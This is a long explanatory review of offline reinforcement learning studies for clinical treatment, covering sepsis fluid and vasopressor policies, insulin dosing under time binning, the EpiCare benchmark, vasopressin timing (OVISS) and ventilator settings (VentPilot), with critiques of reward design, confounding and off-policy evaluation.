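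Tang and colleagues added factoring to BCQ and applied it to real records of 19,287 patients. Clinicians often give very sick patients more than 500 mL of fluid in four hours. Ordinary BCQ almost never recommended this much, but the factored version did so more often. The factored version's estimated value was 91.6, compared with 90.3 for clinicians, but with a standard error of 2.1, the difference could easily be chance. The effective sample size was about 178 of 2,894 test patients, far better than in most of the studies above, because Tang and colleagues had accepted only policies with an effective sample size of at least 200 in the validation data.

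Lee and colleagues relaxed the conditions. Their method requires each drug to act directly on different measurements, but the rest of the patient's condition and the reward may depend on all of them together. A further network combines the separate values, not necessarily by adding them. On sepsis records, with dose grids from 5 × 5 to 14 × 14, the method outperformed both ordinary and factored BCQ. The comparison used only weighted importance sampling with capped weights, so it does not establish that patients would do better.

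In *BraVE*, Landers, Killian and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when harmful combinations are common. They simulated navigation on a grid instead of patients, with 65,536 combinations of moves, some of which led into pits. Without pits, the factored method scored −24 on average, and their own method, which values whole combinations and considers only those in the data, scored −8. When pits filled half the grid's interior, the factored method scored −903 and theirs scored −55. A factored learner adds up the values of the places each move would reach on its own, although the combined move leads somewhere else.

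Few drug combinations are as hazardous as that grid, and pharmacologists already know many of the dangerous ones. Tang and colleagues suggest adding explicit terms for known interactions. Even with a term for every pair, a model of six drugs at five levels each would need only 265 values per state instead of 15,625. But the model can learn a pair's term only from patients who received both drugs.

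## Experiments on simulated patients

In a simulator, researchers can check an off-policy estimate by estimating a new policy's value from simulated records, then running the policy on the virtual patients and comparing the two results. They can't do this with hospital records, which don't include how those patients would have done under the new policy. A program can also explore in a simulator without hurting anyone. Researchers can treat the same virtual patient twice from the same starting point, which lets them calculate the harm rate, a figure no real data set contains.

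Results from simulated patients apply only to effects that the simulator's equations include. For example, infections tend to raise blood glucose. If a diabetes simulator leaves out this effect, a policy that gives infected patients far too little insulin can still pass every test.

Fitting the simulator to real patients does not solve this. *Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care* (2026) describes a simulator learned from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of MIMIC-III. The simulator learns what tended to follow a treatment under past care, so any confounding in the records carries over to the virtual patients. The paper therefore uses it to study admissions, queues and bed use, not to estimate how delayed care affects survival.

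### Insulin decisions at irregular times

Hospital staff may change a treatment within minutes when a patient deteriorates and leave it unchanged for hours when nothing happens. Most RL studies remove this irregularity by dividing the records into fixed intervals, a step called binning. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) reviewed 50 studies of offline RL in healthcare and found that 43 had used data resampled this way. They then tested the effect of binning in the UVA/Padova simulator of type 1 diabetes, which the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal studies before human trials of automated insulin delivery.

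Frost and colleagues used 30 virtual patients (ten adults, ten adolescents and ten children) who differed in traits such as insulin sensitivity and how fast the stomach empties. Eighteen patients supplied the training data, six were used for tuning and six for the final test. The state included the glucose level, the current insulin infusion rate, the time of day and any carbohydrate eaten since the last observation. The action was a new infusion rate, from 0 to 0.5 units per minute. A run lasted 48 hours, or ended early if glucose fell below 0.6 mmol/L or rose above 33.3 mmol/L. They modified the simulator so that the dose could be changed only at random intervals of ten minutes to two hours.

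A program trained online in the simulator played the clinician. The researchers chose a version that reached only 70–80% of its best performance, which left the offline algorithms something to improve on. It produced 10 million transitions, or about 190 years of treatment at ten minutes each. The researchers prepared these data in four ways:

- The unprocessed version kept each decision together with the time until the next one.
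- The ten-minute version treated every time step as a new decision, so a dose held for an hour became six decisions.
- The two-hour version averaged the measurements and doses within each two-hour interval.
- The four-hour version did the same over four hours, the usual interval in sepsis research.

They trained IQL, CQL and behavioural cloning (which only imitates the clinician) on each version. They repeated every combination with 50 random seeds and ran the resulting policies on the six test patients.

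When trained on unprocessed data, IQL and CQL clearly outperformed the simulated clinician. Results worsened as the resampling interval grew from ten minutes to two hours and then to four. Every policy trained on four-hour intervals did worse than the clinician it had learned from, and scores were up to 60% lower than with unprocessed data. Of the policies trained on resampled data, only those trained with IQL on ten-minute steps beat the clinician, and by a modest margin. Only training on unprocessed data consistently improved both the time patients spent in the healthy glucose range and the share of runs that ended early.

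FQE, which fits a model of a fixed policy's Q-values, did not reveal the problem. Its estimates were fairly accurate for policies trained on unprocessed or ten-minute data, but for policies trained on two-hour or four-hour data, it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as those the policies achieved. The FQE model had learned from the same binned data as the policy, so it reproduced the same errors. A hospital that relied on these estimates could start a trial of a policy that treats patients worse than its own staff do.

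The ten-minute version fails for a different reason. A policy trained to revise the dose every ten minutes may choose a high rate for a short burst. At the maximum rate, a patient receives 5 units of insulin in ten minutes but 60 units if the next decision comes two hours later. These policies also performed below expectations when they could act every ten minutes. Frost and colleagues suspect that splitting a two-hour infusion into twelve decisions gives small errors more chances to build up, until the patient reaches a state that the training data do not contain.

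### Causes recorded as effects

To find out whether binning distorts real records too, Frost and colleagues examined 12,238 intensive care patients in MIMIC-IV who had received continuous insulin. They found 39,342 high glucose readings followed by an increase in insulin, with a median gap of 14 minutes, and 2,049 low readings followed by a reduction or a stop, with a median gap of 8 minutes.

Suppose a patient's glucose is normal all morning but reaches 14 mmol/L at 12:10, and a nurse raises the insulin rate at 12:24. If the data are divided into four-hour intervals, both events fall between 12:00 and 16:00. If researchers pair the treatment with the average measurements from that same interval, the state includes readings from after 12:24, when the insulin had already begun to work. The program then learns from information the nurse did not have. Methodologists call this look-ahead bias.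 The recommended correction is to pair each treatment with the measurements from the previous interval.

In this case the correction creates another error. The higher insulin rate now comes after a normal morning and before the high glucose reading. A program trained on many such records could learn that insulin raises glucose.

Frost and colleagues found this reversal in over 70% of the pairs, and more often with longer intervals. This is unsurprising because the gaps are short. If interval boundaries fall at random, two events 14 minutes apart are in the same one-hour interval 77% of the time and the same four-hour interval 94% of the time.

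Averaging also hides dangerous readings. Glucose values of 3.2, 6.5 and 11.0 mmol/L average 6.9, which is normal, although the first is too low and the last is too high. Several decisions may also merge into one. Decisions in the simulator came 65 minutes apart on average, so a four-hour interval combined three or four of them.

Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the real decision times and using a **semi-Markov decision process**, which makes the time between decisions part of the problem. If a decision stays in force for $\Delta t$ time steps, the learning target becomes

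$$\sum_{i=0}^{\Delta t-1}\gamma^{i}\,p_{t+i+1} \;+\; \gamma^{\Delta t}\,V(s')$$

where $p$ is the reward at each time step and $V(s')$ is the estimated value of the state at the next decision. With a discount factor of 0.99 per ten-minute step, that value counts for 0.99 of its size after ten minutes and 0.89 after two hours. Fatemi, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare*, had already proposed this framework for medical records, but only one of the 50 studies in Frost and colleagues' review explicitly modelled irregular decision times.

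The 60% loss may not carry over to other treatments. The simulator's state contains only a few measurements, so binning may destroy a larger share of the useful information than it would in intensive care. The intervals between decisions were random and unrelated to the patient's condition, whereas real staff return sooner to a patient who is getting worse. The experiment did not include algorithms that learn an explicit model of how patients change. Running fifty seeds showed that the result does not depend on a lucky training run, but there were only six test patients. The reversal of cause and effect is firmer evidence because it occurred in real records.

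### Step length in sepsis

Sun and Tang compared step lengths for sepsis using only records from 18,377 intensive care stays of at least eight hours. They paired each state with the treatment in the following interval. This avoids look-ahead bias, but Frost and colleagues found reversed pairs in data arranged this way.

A fair comparison requires testing every policy on the same records. When Sun and Tang tested a four-hour policy on one-hour records, they repeated each dose for four steps. When they tested a one-hour policy on four-hour records, they could calculate only its first dose, because the records omitted the patient's condition at the hours in between, so they assumed that the policy repeated that dose. Tests on four-hour records therefore cannot measure the main potential benefit of short steps, which is reacting sooner.

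On a scale where survival scores 100, the two-hour policy had an estimated value of 96.3 on one-hour records, the eight-hour policy 93.3, and clinicians 94.1. The 95% confidence interval for the two-hour policy ran from 94.1 to 98.0, and the effective sample size was only 47 out of about 2,760 test patients. On four-hour records, all four policies scored between 94.4 and 94.9. These figures come from policies that used similar recorded states to estimate what clinicians would do. When a neural network made that estimate instead, the eight-hour policy scored highest on the same one-hour records.

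Short time steps also add decisions, which reduces the effective sample size. Among the candidate policies, that size reached more than 350 on eight-hour records but only about 80 on one-hour records. Sun and Tang show that the choice of time step changes the policy and its estimated value. They cannot show which step is safest for patients, because all their estimates come from binned records, and FQE gave misleading estimates on records of that kind in the diabetes simulator.

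### EpiCare: invented diseases with hidden states

A simulator can also test algorithms on a general type of problem without imitating a particular disease. *EpiCare* (Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick, 2024) uses eight artificial diseases, each with 16 hidden states, 16 treatments and eight symptoms. The program receives only the symptoms, which overlap between states, and has up to eight attempts to cure the patient. Each treatment works in only a few states. A cure earns a large reward, while treatments and continuing symptoms carry small penalties. If any symptom becomes extreme, the episode ends with an adverse event and a penalty as large as the reward for a cure.

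For each disease, the algorithms learned from 131,072 simulated patients in a trial that chose treatments at random at every step, with better treatments more likely to be chosen. The comparison policy, standard care, imitates a clinician who knows how well each treatment works on average but cannot identify the hidden state. It shifts away from treatments that have failed in the current patient and avoids those that would worsen an already severe symptom. The last column gives the typical error in predicting a policy's score by weighted importance sampling from another 131,072 patients.

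| Policy | Score | Patients cured | Adverse events per 10,000 patients | Error of predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor who sees the hidden state | 95.2 | 100% | 2 | |
| CQL | 78.0 | 95% | 20 | 10.7 |
| Deep Q-learning | 75.2 | 94% | 25 | 10.9 |
| IQL | 72.5 | 91% | 22 | 35.0 |
| TD3+BC | 52.3 | 80% | 31 | 36.2 |
| Standard care | 39.3 | 72% | 31 | |
| Behavioural cloning | 18.5 | 59% | 45 | 2.3 |
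| AWAC | 17.1 | 55% | 36 | 4.3 |
| EDAC | 2.4 | 47% | 46 | 61.4 |
| Random treatment | −0.1 | 47% | 55 | |

Four algorithms scored higher than standard care, and three of them also caused fewer adverse events. TD3+BC, which penalises distance from the recorded treatment, cured more patients than standard care but was no safer. EDAC, the algorithm with the highest FQE value in Yousuf and colleagues' ventilator study, did barely better than random treatment. This may be partly because Hargrave and colleagues had to adapt it from continuous doses to a choice among 16 treatments. Still, the result is a reason to doubt its high estimated value on the ventilator records.

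The successful algorithms needed a lot of data. Deep Q-learning was the first to overtake standard care, at 2,048 patients; the largest real trial of this sequentially randomised type had 2,876. On one of the diseases, standard care scored 47.8. After training on 2,048 patients, deep Q-learning scored 52.9, CQL 38.1 and IQL 25.5. With fewer than 256 patients, deep Q-learning did worse than random treatment. More data did little to reduce adverse events, probably because the algorithms optimise the average score and have no separate way to avoid rare harm.

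Hospital records also differ from a randomised trial, because doctors usually choose the treatment they think best. When Hargrave and colleagues trained the algorithms on records of standard care for the same disease, CQL's score fell from 79.4 to 54.3 and IQL's from 76.5 to 42.6. Deep Q-learning's score fell from 77.0 to −59.6, far below that of random treatment. Only CQL and TD3+BC still beat standard care. Extrapolation error probably caused these drops, because standard care leaves many treatments untried in many states.

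Off-policy evaluation worked well only for AWAC and behavioural cloning, the policies most similar to the one that produced the data, and neither was worth using. CQL outperformed standard care by 38.7 points. The typical error in estimating its score was 10.7 points with weighted importance sampling, the best of five methods, but 37.7 with ordinary importance sampling and 106.4 with a simple regression model. Across the trained policies, Hargrave and colleagues saw no relationship between the estimated and true scores, even with a test set many times larger than most clinical data sets. They did not test FQE, so its accuracy on this benchmark is unknown.

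They then made patients with the same disease state differ in four ways: how the disease progressed, how likely each treatment was to work, how treatment changed the symptoms, and how severe a symptom had to be to end the episode. For instance, the chance that a treatment would cure a particular patient could be anywhere from 0.25 to 1.75 times its usual value. With these differences, CQL's average score fell from 77.4 to 60.5.

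EpiCare is easier than treating real patients because every disease state has at least one treatment with a high chance of curing it immediately. CQL did best with a discount factor of 0, which makes the program consider only the next reward, and deep Q-learning did best with 0.1. A discount factor of 0 also removes bootstrapping, and with it the danger of divergence. CQL's success in the table is therefore little evidence that it would work for sepsis, where the reward may come twenty decisions later.

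The researchers also decided when to stop training by watching how well the policies performed. IQL's performance peaked and then declined, and the best stopping point depended on the amount of data. A hospital could not find that point without trying the policies on patients. Hargrave and colleagues expect real care to be harder than their benchmark, and regard their results as an upper limit on what these methods would achieve in practice.

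### Faulty readings and penalties for harm

A policy can work in a simulator because its measurements there are more exact than real ones. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (2026) tested this on virtual patients whose treatment depended on PSA, a blood marker of prostate cancer. The comparison included AT50, a fixed rule that pauses the drug when PSA has halved and resumes it when PSA returns to its starting level. The table gives the average months before the cancer progressed. The harm rates in brackets are presumably relative to continuous treatment.

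| Treatment | Exact PSA readings | Readings with random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 15.8 | 15.8 |
| AT50 | 29.6 (28.4%) | 16.5 (43.8%) |
| RL policy trained on exact readings | 50.4 (0.2%) | 33.0 (14.4%) |

Faulty PSA readings do not affect continuous treatment, which ignores PSA. With these readings, the RL policy still had twice the average of continuous treatment, but about one patient in seven now did worse. Repeated training would not have exposed this weakness, because three training runs gave almost identical averages of 48.3, 48.7 and 48.3 months with exact readings on 32 virtual patients fitted to real ones.

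Researchers can also use simulators to measure the effect of a safety penalty. *Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation* compared versions of its dose-finding program with and without a penalty for severe side effects. With a small penalty, 56.1% of trials ended with the correct dose, and an average of 6.5 patients per trial had severe side effects. Without a penalty, about 60% of trials found the correct dose, but between 9.1 and 9.8 patients per trial had severe side effects. Each additional trial that found the correct dose thus came with very roughly 60 to 100 more cases of severe side effects. Someone still has to decide whether finding the correct dose more often justifies that harm.

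Zhao warns that developers should not express an absolute clinical prohibition only as a large negative reward, because a program can trade it against other gains. The reward in Frost and colleagues' diabetes experiment illustrates the problem. A run that ends at an extreme glucose level loses 10,000 points. By their formula, ten minutes at the ideal glucose level earn 51 points, and ten minutes at the edge of the healthy range earn about 0. Raising the risk of an extreme level by one percentage point therefore lowers the average score by at most 247 points, 100 from the penalty and up to 147 from lost later rewards. Spending fifty minutes at the ideal level instead of at the edge adds 255. A policy that accepted the extra risk to gain those fifty minutes would score higher, although glucose below 0.6 mmol/L can kill.

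Treating one patient with an antibiotic can make the drug less effective for the next. *abx_amr_simulator* (2026) is a simulator for testing prescribing policies when bacteria can become resistant. A developer might penalise resistance in the reward, but a stronger penalty will not necessarily reduce it. A penalty for resistance to one drug could lead a program to prescribe another more often, which could increase resistance to that second drug. In a simulator, researchers can run the policy over many successive patients and measure total resistance directly, instead of relying on the penalised score.

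### Learning from simulated consultations

More recently, *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) used online RL to train a version of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to conduct medical consultations. The state is the conversation so far, and the action is the next message or an entry in the patient's notes. A consultation can include up to 60 messages and eight uses of software tools. A second language model plays the patient, drawing on about 57,000 generated cases. An automated grader scores the diagnosis, the treatment plan, communication and other qualities, and penalizes safety failures.

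One simulated patient has swollen lips and suspects an allergy. She says she takes "a blood pressure pill" but names it only if the doctor asks. Some blood pressure drugs can cause this kind of swelling, so a program that settles on an allergy before asking for the name will miss a possible cause. Other simulated patients resist advice or try to manipulate the doctor.

After training, the share of accurate diagnoses in these difficult conversations rose from 81% to 88%, and the rate of missed warning signs fell by 31%. Experienced clinicians, who did not know which version they were judging, preferred the trained program to the original in 87.6% of 97 cases. The gains extended to cancer cases, which the training had not included. However, these gains are relative to the untrained model, and the experiment did not test whether patients would have been healthier. The reward came from a grader's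 assessment of the consultation, so a treatment plan could score well without anyone observing its effects. Gemini models also played both doctor and patient, so training could reinforce any errors they share about how people describe an illness.

Liévin and colleagues call for tests with real patients before clinical use. Rare dangers need particular attention in those tests, because a comparison of 97 consultations would include, on average, only about one case of a danger that arises once in a hundred. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026), which studied simpler artificial consultations, warns that a better average can hide worse results in rare, grave cases. It also lists failures that such simulations can expose, including acting too early, asking unnecessary questions and escalating care without good reason.

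## Studies of intensive care records

Hospital records come from real patients, so they reflect effects that a simulator's equations may leave out. They are also plentiful, while intensive care has few conclusive trials. The review *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* reports that only 9% of treatment recommendations in intensive care rest on randomised trials, and that most trials in the field have had negative findings. Researchers have used RL to search these records for better treatment rules than the trials have provided.

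### The AI Clinician

Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. *Artificial intelligence in health care* describes the Imperial College London system as a proof of concept. The system learned when to give fluid and vasopressors from 17,083 admissions in MIMIC-III, divided into four-hour steps. At each step, a clustering algorithm assigned the patient to one of 750 states based on 48 measurements. The actions were the 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor described earlier. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* still used the same 25 actions in November 2026. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

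With only 750 states, the researchers could use a table instead of a neural network. They counted how often each dose had led from one state to another, left out doses that doctors had rarely given in a state, and calculated the best policy from the counts. This calculation always converges, but the resulting policy can be no better than the counts. The table has 18,750 combinations of state and dose. Gottesman and colleagues found an average of about 13 steps per admission in a similar group of patients. At that rate, there would be about twelve examples per combination even if doctors had spread their choices evenly.

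Komorowski and colleagues repeated the process 500 times with different random divisions of the data. They estimated the value of each policy by weighted importance sampling and kept the policy whose lower confidence limit was highest. They tested it on 79,073 admissions from a second American database. The policy's estimated value was higher than that of the clinicians' treatment, and mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched its recommendations. On average, it recommended more vasopressor and less fluid than the clinicians gave.

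Choosing the best of 500 policies causes a form of maximisation bias. If all 500 were equally good and their estimates had independent errors, the highest estimate would be about three standard errors too high. Testing on a second database removes that bias but not confounding, since doctors there also treated sicker patients differently. The finding about matching doses is also weak evidence, because Gottesman and colleagues got similar curves from random doses. They also found, in a similar sepsis problem, that few patients receive every treatment a learned policy recommends.

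Jeter and colleagues (2019) examined the doses that the AI Clinician recommended for individual patients and questioned some of them. The policy picks one dose for a whole group of patients, so a small change in one measurement can move a patient into another group with a very different dose. The reward does not penalize such jumps, although suddenly stopping a vasopressor can make blood pressure collapse.

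The results of these studies also depend on choices that have little to do with medicine. *Position* (2024) ran more than 17,000 evaluations on a public sepsis dataset and found that the performance of RL algorithms varied considerably with the evaluation measure and with how researchers defined the decision problem. In some set-ups, random policies scored higher than trained ones. Similarly, the earlier *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* found that retraining a sepsis network from a different random start changed the doses it recommended.

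Members of the original team have since worked on some of these problems. Festor and colleagues (2022), including Komorowski, defined four kinds of hazardous dosing decision with help from clinical experts. The AI Clinician made fewer such decisions than doctors in three of the four scenarios, with no clear difference in the fourth. After the researchers changed the reward to discourage these decisions and retrained the system, it made fewer still, with no loss of estimated performance. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020), from the same research group, kept its policy close to clinicians' choices and compared the two on the same patient histories, as a step before any trial. Neither study measured what happens to patients who receive the recommended doses. *ICU-Sepsis* (2024) presents a benchmark, built from real sepsis records as a table of states, only for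 comparing algorithms, and explicitly warns against using its results to guide medical practice.

### When to add vasopressin

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, studied the narrower question of when to start vasopressin. Doctors usually treat septic shock first with the vasopressor norepinephrine and may add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, if blood pressure stays low. Trials have not established the best time to add it. The study, known as OVISS, covered 14,453 patients already receiving norepinephrine at 232 American hospitals.

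Kalimouttou and colleagues trained the model on records from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals. They divided each stay into one-hour steps, up to 120 hours, and the only choice at each step was whether to start vasopressin. The state combined the patient's characteristics at the onset of shock with 14 variables that could change every hour, including blood pressure, norepinephrine dose and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen. They used fitted Q-iteration with a discount factor of 0.99 and tested the resulting rule on 628 other patients from the same hospitals and 10,217 patients from three other sets of records.

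In those 10,217 patients, the rule would have started vasopressin far more often than doctors did. The other rows of the table give medians at the time of starting:

| | Clinicians | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Hours since the onset of shock | 5 | 4 |
| Norepinephrine dose (µg per kg per minute) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Organ-failure score (0–24, higher is worse) | 9 | 7 |

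The rule scored an estimated 31 points higher on the study's reward scale under weighted importance sampling (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). Among the 628 patients from the original hospitals, the estimated difference was 15 points, but the interval of −48 to 129 was too wide to show which was better.

The best-known result comes from a second analysis, in which the researchers recorded whether the clinician's action matched the rule's in every hour of every stay. They compared the odds of death in hours with and without a match, weighting the data to balance measured differences between patients. A match was associated with lower odds of dying in hospital (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91) and of starting dialysis or a similar kidney treatment (odds ratio 0.47). The odds of needing a ventilator did not differ.

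This analysis also counted the rule and the doctor as agreeing in any hour when neither started vasopressin. Doctors gave vasopressin at some point to 2,362 of the patients for whom the rule recommended it, but only 338 of them (14%) received it in the recommended hour. Roughly 6,500 others would have received it under the rule but never did. The model's training records included only 908 patients who had received vasopressin, so it had few examples from which to learn the best hour to start.

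### Points that can outweigh a death

The choice of reward may explain part of the model's preference for vasopressin. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, an appraisal on a website that reviews intensive care studies, lists the points:

- −20 for death, applied to the last hour of the stay
- +1 for each hour survived
- +3 if the organ-failure score fell over the next six hours
- +1 if lactate fell over the next six hours
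- +1 if a blood pressure below 65 mmHg reached 65 or more within four hours
- +1 if the norepinephrine dose fell over the next four hours

Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC’S of AI*, warn that repeated small rewards can together outweigh the penalty for death. The Bottom Line gives an example. A patient who leaves intensive care alive after 24 hours collects 24 points for survival. A patient who dies there after 44 hours collects 44 and loses 20 for dying, for the same total. With discounting at 0.99 per hour, the patient who dies scores slightly higher, about 22.8 against 21.4, because the death comes late enough for its penalty to lose a third of its weight.

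Starting vasopressin can earn the point for norepinephrine even if it does not improve survival, because trials have found that vasopressin lets doctors give less norepinephrine. The reward at each step also covers the next several hours, so it can count the same improvement more than once. A single lasting fall in the organ-failure score could earn three points at each of six successive steps, for a total of 18, which is almost enough to offset the penalty for a death.

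When the researchers checked each component of the reward separately, the estimated difference for mortality alone also favoured the rule. But the model had learned the rule from the combined reward. They repeated the study with equal weight on every component, and the mortality result was no longer statistically significant. Murray and colleagues point out that equal weights make death count for even less, so this version does not address their concern. They recommend a test in which the smaller rewards can never add up to more than the penalty for death.

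Two other changes weakened the result. With two-hour steps, it was not significant. With a discount factor of 0.95, the odds ratio moved to 0.91, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.11. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 per hour reduces the weight of an outcome a day ahead from 79% to 29%, which substantially changes what the model optimizes. Losing statistical significance does not show that the benefit is absent, and the interval at 0.95 still includes the original estimate. But there is no medical reason to prefer one-hour steps and a discount factor of 0.99, and a doctor deciding whether to trust the rule would want the result to hold under such changes.

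### What the records left out

Murray and colleagues also question whether 14 hourly variables describe a patient with septic shock well enough. Under the Markov assumption, these variables must capture recent trends and earlier treatment. They omit the source of the infection, when doctors removed or drained it, and whether the patient received the right antibiotics in time. The Bottom Line adds that doctors may base treatment decisions on signs missing from the records, such as an ultrasound scan of the heart or how quickly colour returns to a pressed fingertip.

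Such gaps could bias the result in either direction. Doctors tend to give vasopressin to sicker patients, which would make the drug look worse than it is. But Kalimouttou and colleagues acknowledge that early vasopressin may be a sign of closer attention from staff, which would make the rule look better than it is.

The researchers measured how sensitive their result was to unrecorded differences by calculating an **E-value**. This is the smallest strength of association that an unrecorded factor would need with both the treatment and the outcome, beyond the recorded factors, to explain the whole result. For a risk ratio above 1, it is

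$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

Death was common in these patients, so the odds ratio overstates the difference in risk. The usual approximation takes the square root of the odds ratio, 0.81, which gives a risk ratio of 0.90. Its inverse is 1.11, and the E-value formula converts this to 1.46, the published value. A factor could therefore account for the result if it was 1.46 times as common among patients whose care matched the rule and lowered the risk of death by a similar ratio. Prompt, effective antibiotics might plausibly have an influence of that size.

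An even weaker factor could make the result inconclusive. The same calculation gives an E-value of about 1.27 for 0.91, the end of the confidence interval closest to no effect. Even a large E-value would not have ruled out confounding. Rhee obtained an E-value of 18.4 in stroke records for an apparent improvement that the study attributes to confounding carried by the reward.

Kalimouttou and colleagues also ran two tests that should find no effect if the method works. In one, they changed the outcome from death to whether death occurred in an odd- or even-numbered hour. In the other, they replaced the learned rule with one that started vasopressin two hours after shock began in every patient. Neither test found a significant association, which is some reassurance about the statistical method. However, sicker patients are no more likely to die in odd hours than in even ones, so the first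 test would probably find no association even if severity strongly distorted the main result.

When the researchers added characteristics of the hospital and intensive care unit for the largest group of patients, the odds ratio was 0.87, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.01. They call this consistent with the main finding. The estimate is in the same direction, but the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect.

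### Simpler rules and earlier trials

Kalimouttou and colleagues compared their rule with three simple ones, since a complicated rule is worth using only if it does better. The simple rules were to start vasopressin when lactate exceeds 4 mmol/L, when the norepinephrine dose exceeds 0.7, or when blood pressure is below 65 mmHg at least 12 hours after the onset of shock. Following any of these three was associated with higher odds of death than the clinicians' usual care.

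These rules were easy to beat. Doctors in the study typically started vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.37, so a threshold of 0.7 would delay it well beyond their usual practice. Patients who reach any of the three thresholds are also very ill, and incomplete adjustment for that would make the rules look harmful. Murray and colleagues suggest thresholds closer to current guidance, such as a lactate above 2, a norepinephrine dose above 0.25, or six hours after the onset of shock. The learned rule typically started the drug at a lactate of 2.5, a dose of 0.20 and four hours. If starting early helps, a single early threshold might do as well as the model, but the study did not test one.

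Randomised trials give less reason to expect a large benefit. Murray and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of vasopressin and similar drugs in septic shock, which found a relative risk of death of 0.95 (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.04). About 41% of the 10,217 patients in the OVISS comparison died. At that mortality, a relative risk of 0.95 would mean two fewer deaths per 100 patients, with a confidence interval from five fewer to nearly two more. An odds ratio of 0.81 over the whole stay would mean about five fewer.

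The two results do not strictly conflict, because the trials did not test the timing that OVISS recommends. If vasopressin helps some patients when given early but does not help others at all, a trial in a mixed group could miss the benefit. An analysis of VASST, a major vasopressin trial, suggested that patients with less severe shock benefited more, but the difference between them and the rest was not statistically significant (P = 0.10). OVISS therefore provides a reasonable hypothesis for a trial of earlier vasopressin, but not enough evidence to give the drug to 87% of patients.

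Murray and colleagues also praise the study's external validation, adherence to reporting standards and broad sensitivity tests. Those tests show how much the result depends on the reward and the length of the time steps. Many studies of learned treatment policies report only one set-up, so readers cannot tell whether their results are just as fragile.

### From one hospital to another

Hospitals differ in their patients, their habits and the way they keep records. The OVISS data show how much:

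| Records | Patients | On a ventilator at onset of shock | Given vasopressin | Norepinephrine dose when doctors started it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California (training and tuning) | 3,608 | 19% | 25% | 0.14 |
| MIMIC-IV (Boston) | 3,056 | 1% | 49% | 0.28 |
| eICU (208 US hospitals) | 910 | 8% | 20% | 0.68 |
| Pittsburgh health system | 6,251 | 57% | 24% | 0.60 |

Doctors in the eICU hospitals typically waited to start vasopressin until the norepinephrine dose was almost five times as high as in California. The model learned from the California doctors, who started vasopressin early when they used it, and this may help to explain why its rule seems early compared with practice elsewhere. Their practice cannot explain how often the rule recommends the drug, though, because they gave it to only a quarter of their patients. Under the rule, 87–89% of patients in each of the other three groups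 would have received it.

The ventilator column ranges from 1% to 57%. Differences between patients alone are unlikely to explain so wide a range, so the databases probably differed in what they recorded, or when. Because ventilation was one of the model's inputs, the model could receive the same value for a patient breathing unaided at one hospital and a patient at another whose ventilation was not recorded.

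Even the diagnosis of septic shock may not transfer between databases. Murray and colleagues argue that MIMIC-IV and eICU lack the information needed to identify it reliably by the current definition. They also cite evidence that small differences in how researchers apply the definition can change which patients a study includes and how those patients fare. The association between agreement and survival nevertheless had the same direction in all three external groups, so the model is unlikely to have simply memorised quirks of the California records. This consistency is weaker evidence against confounding, because more attentive staff at any hospital might both start vasopressin early and save more patients.

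Moving a policy to another department of the same hospital can be even harder. *Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care* (Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the AI Clinician could be used earlier, in the emergency department, where doctors make many of the decisive choices about sepsis. The researchers, who included Komorowski and several members of the OVISS team, questioned whether emergency records contain enough information for such a model.

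The AI Clinician's state needs 48 measurements, but a patient who has just arrived may have had only a few basic checks, with blood tests still at the laboratory. A program can fill the gaps with typical values, but these can make the patient look more typical than they are. The system's four-hour step is also too long. International guidelines suggest giving the first large volume of fluid within three hours, so that whole treatment can fall inside the first step. The model also learned from patients already admitted to intensive care. Many people with suspected sepsis in an emergency department have milder illness, and those records offer little guidance for them.

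### VentPilot and the meaning of agreement

VentPilot recommends settings for mechanical ventilators. Researchers from Seoul National University Hospital, the Mayo Clinic, Weill Cornell and New York University published it in the *Journal of Intensive Care* on 1 October 2026. It uses offline RL on patient records and accounts for intensive care doctors' preferences. According to Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026), the study included 3,002 adults for development, 283 from the Seoul hospital for internal validation and 1,011 from the Mayo Clinic for external validation.

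Nonalgorithmic reports that, after weighting for measured differences, patients whose care agreed more closely with VentPilot's advice had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in Seoul and 3.1 more at the Mayo Clinic. Studies usually count these days over four weeks and give patients who die a score of zero, so either difference would be a major benefit if the recommendations caused it. Fitted Q-evaluation also favoured VentPilot over clinicians, but its result is on the scale of the study's reward and cannot confirm the number of days.

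No patient in this comparison received treatment guided by VentPilot. Azra Bihorac, who writes Nonalgorithmic and whose own research group works on similar methods, points out that agreement with an algorithm may be more common in patients who are easier to manage. Suppose, for example, that half of the patients have an uncomplicated illness and average 22 ventilator-free days, while the other half average 8, whatever settings they receive. If care resembles the recommendations in 68% of the uncomplicated cases and 32% of the difficult ones, patients with high agreement average 17.5 days and the rest average 12.5, a five-day difference that the settings did not cause.

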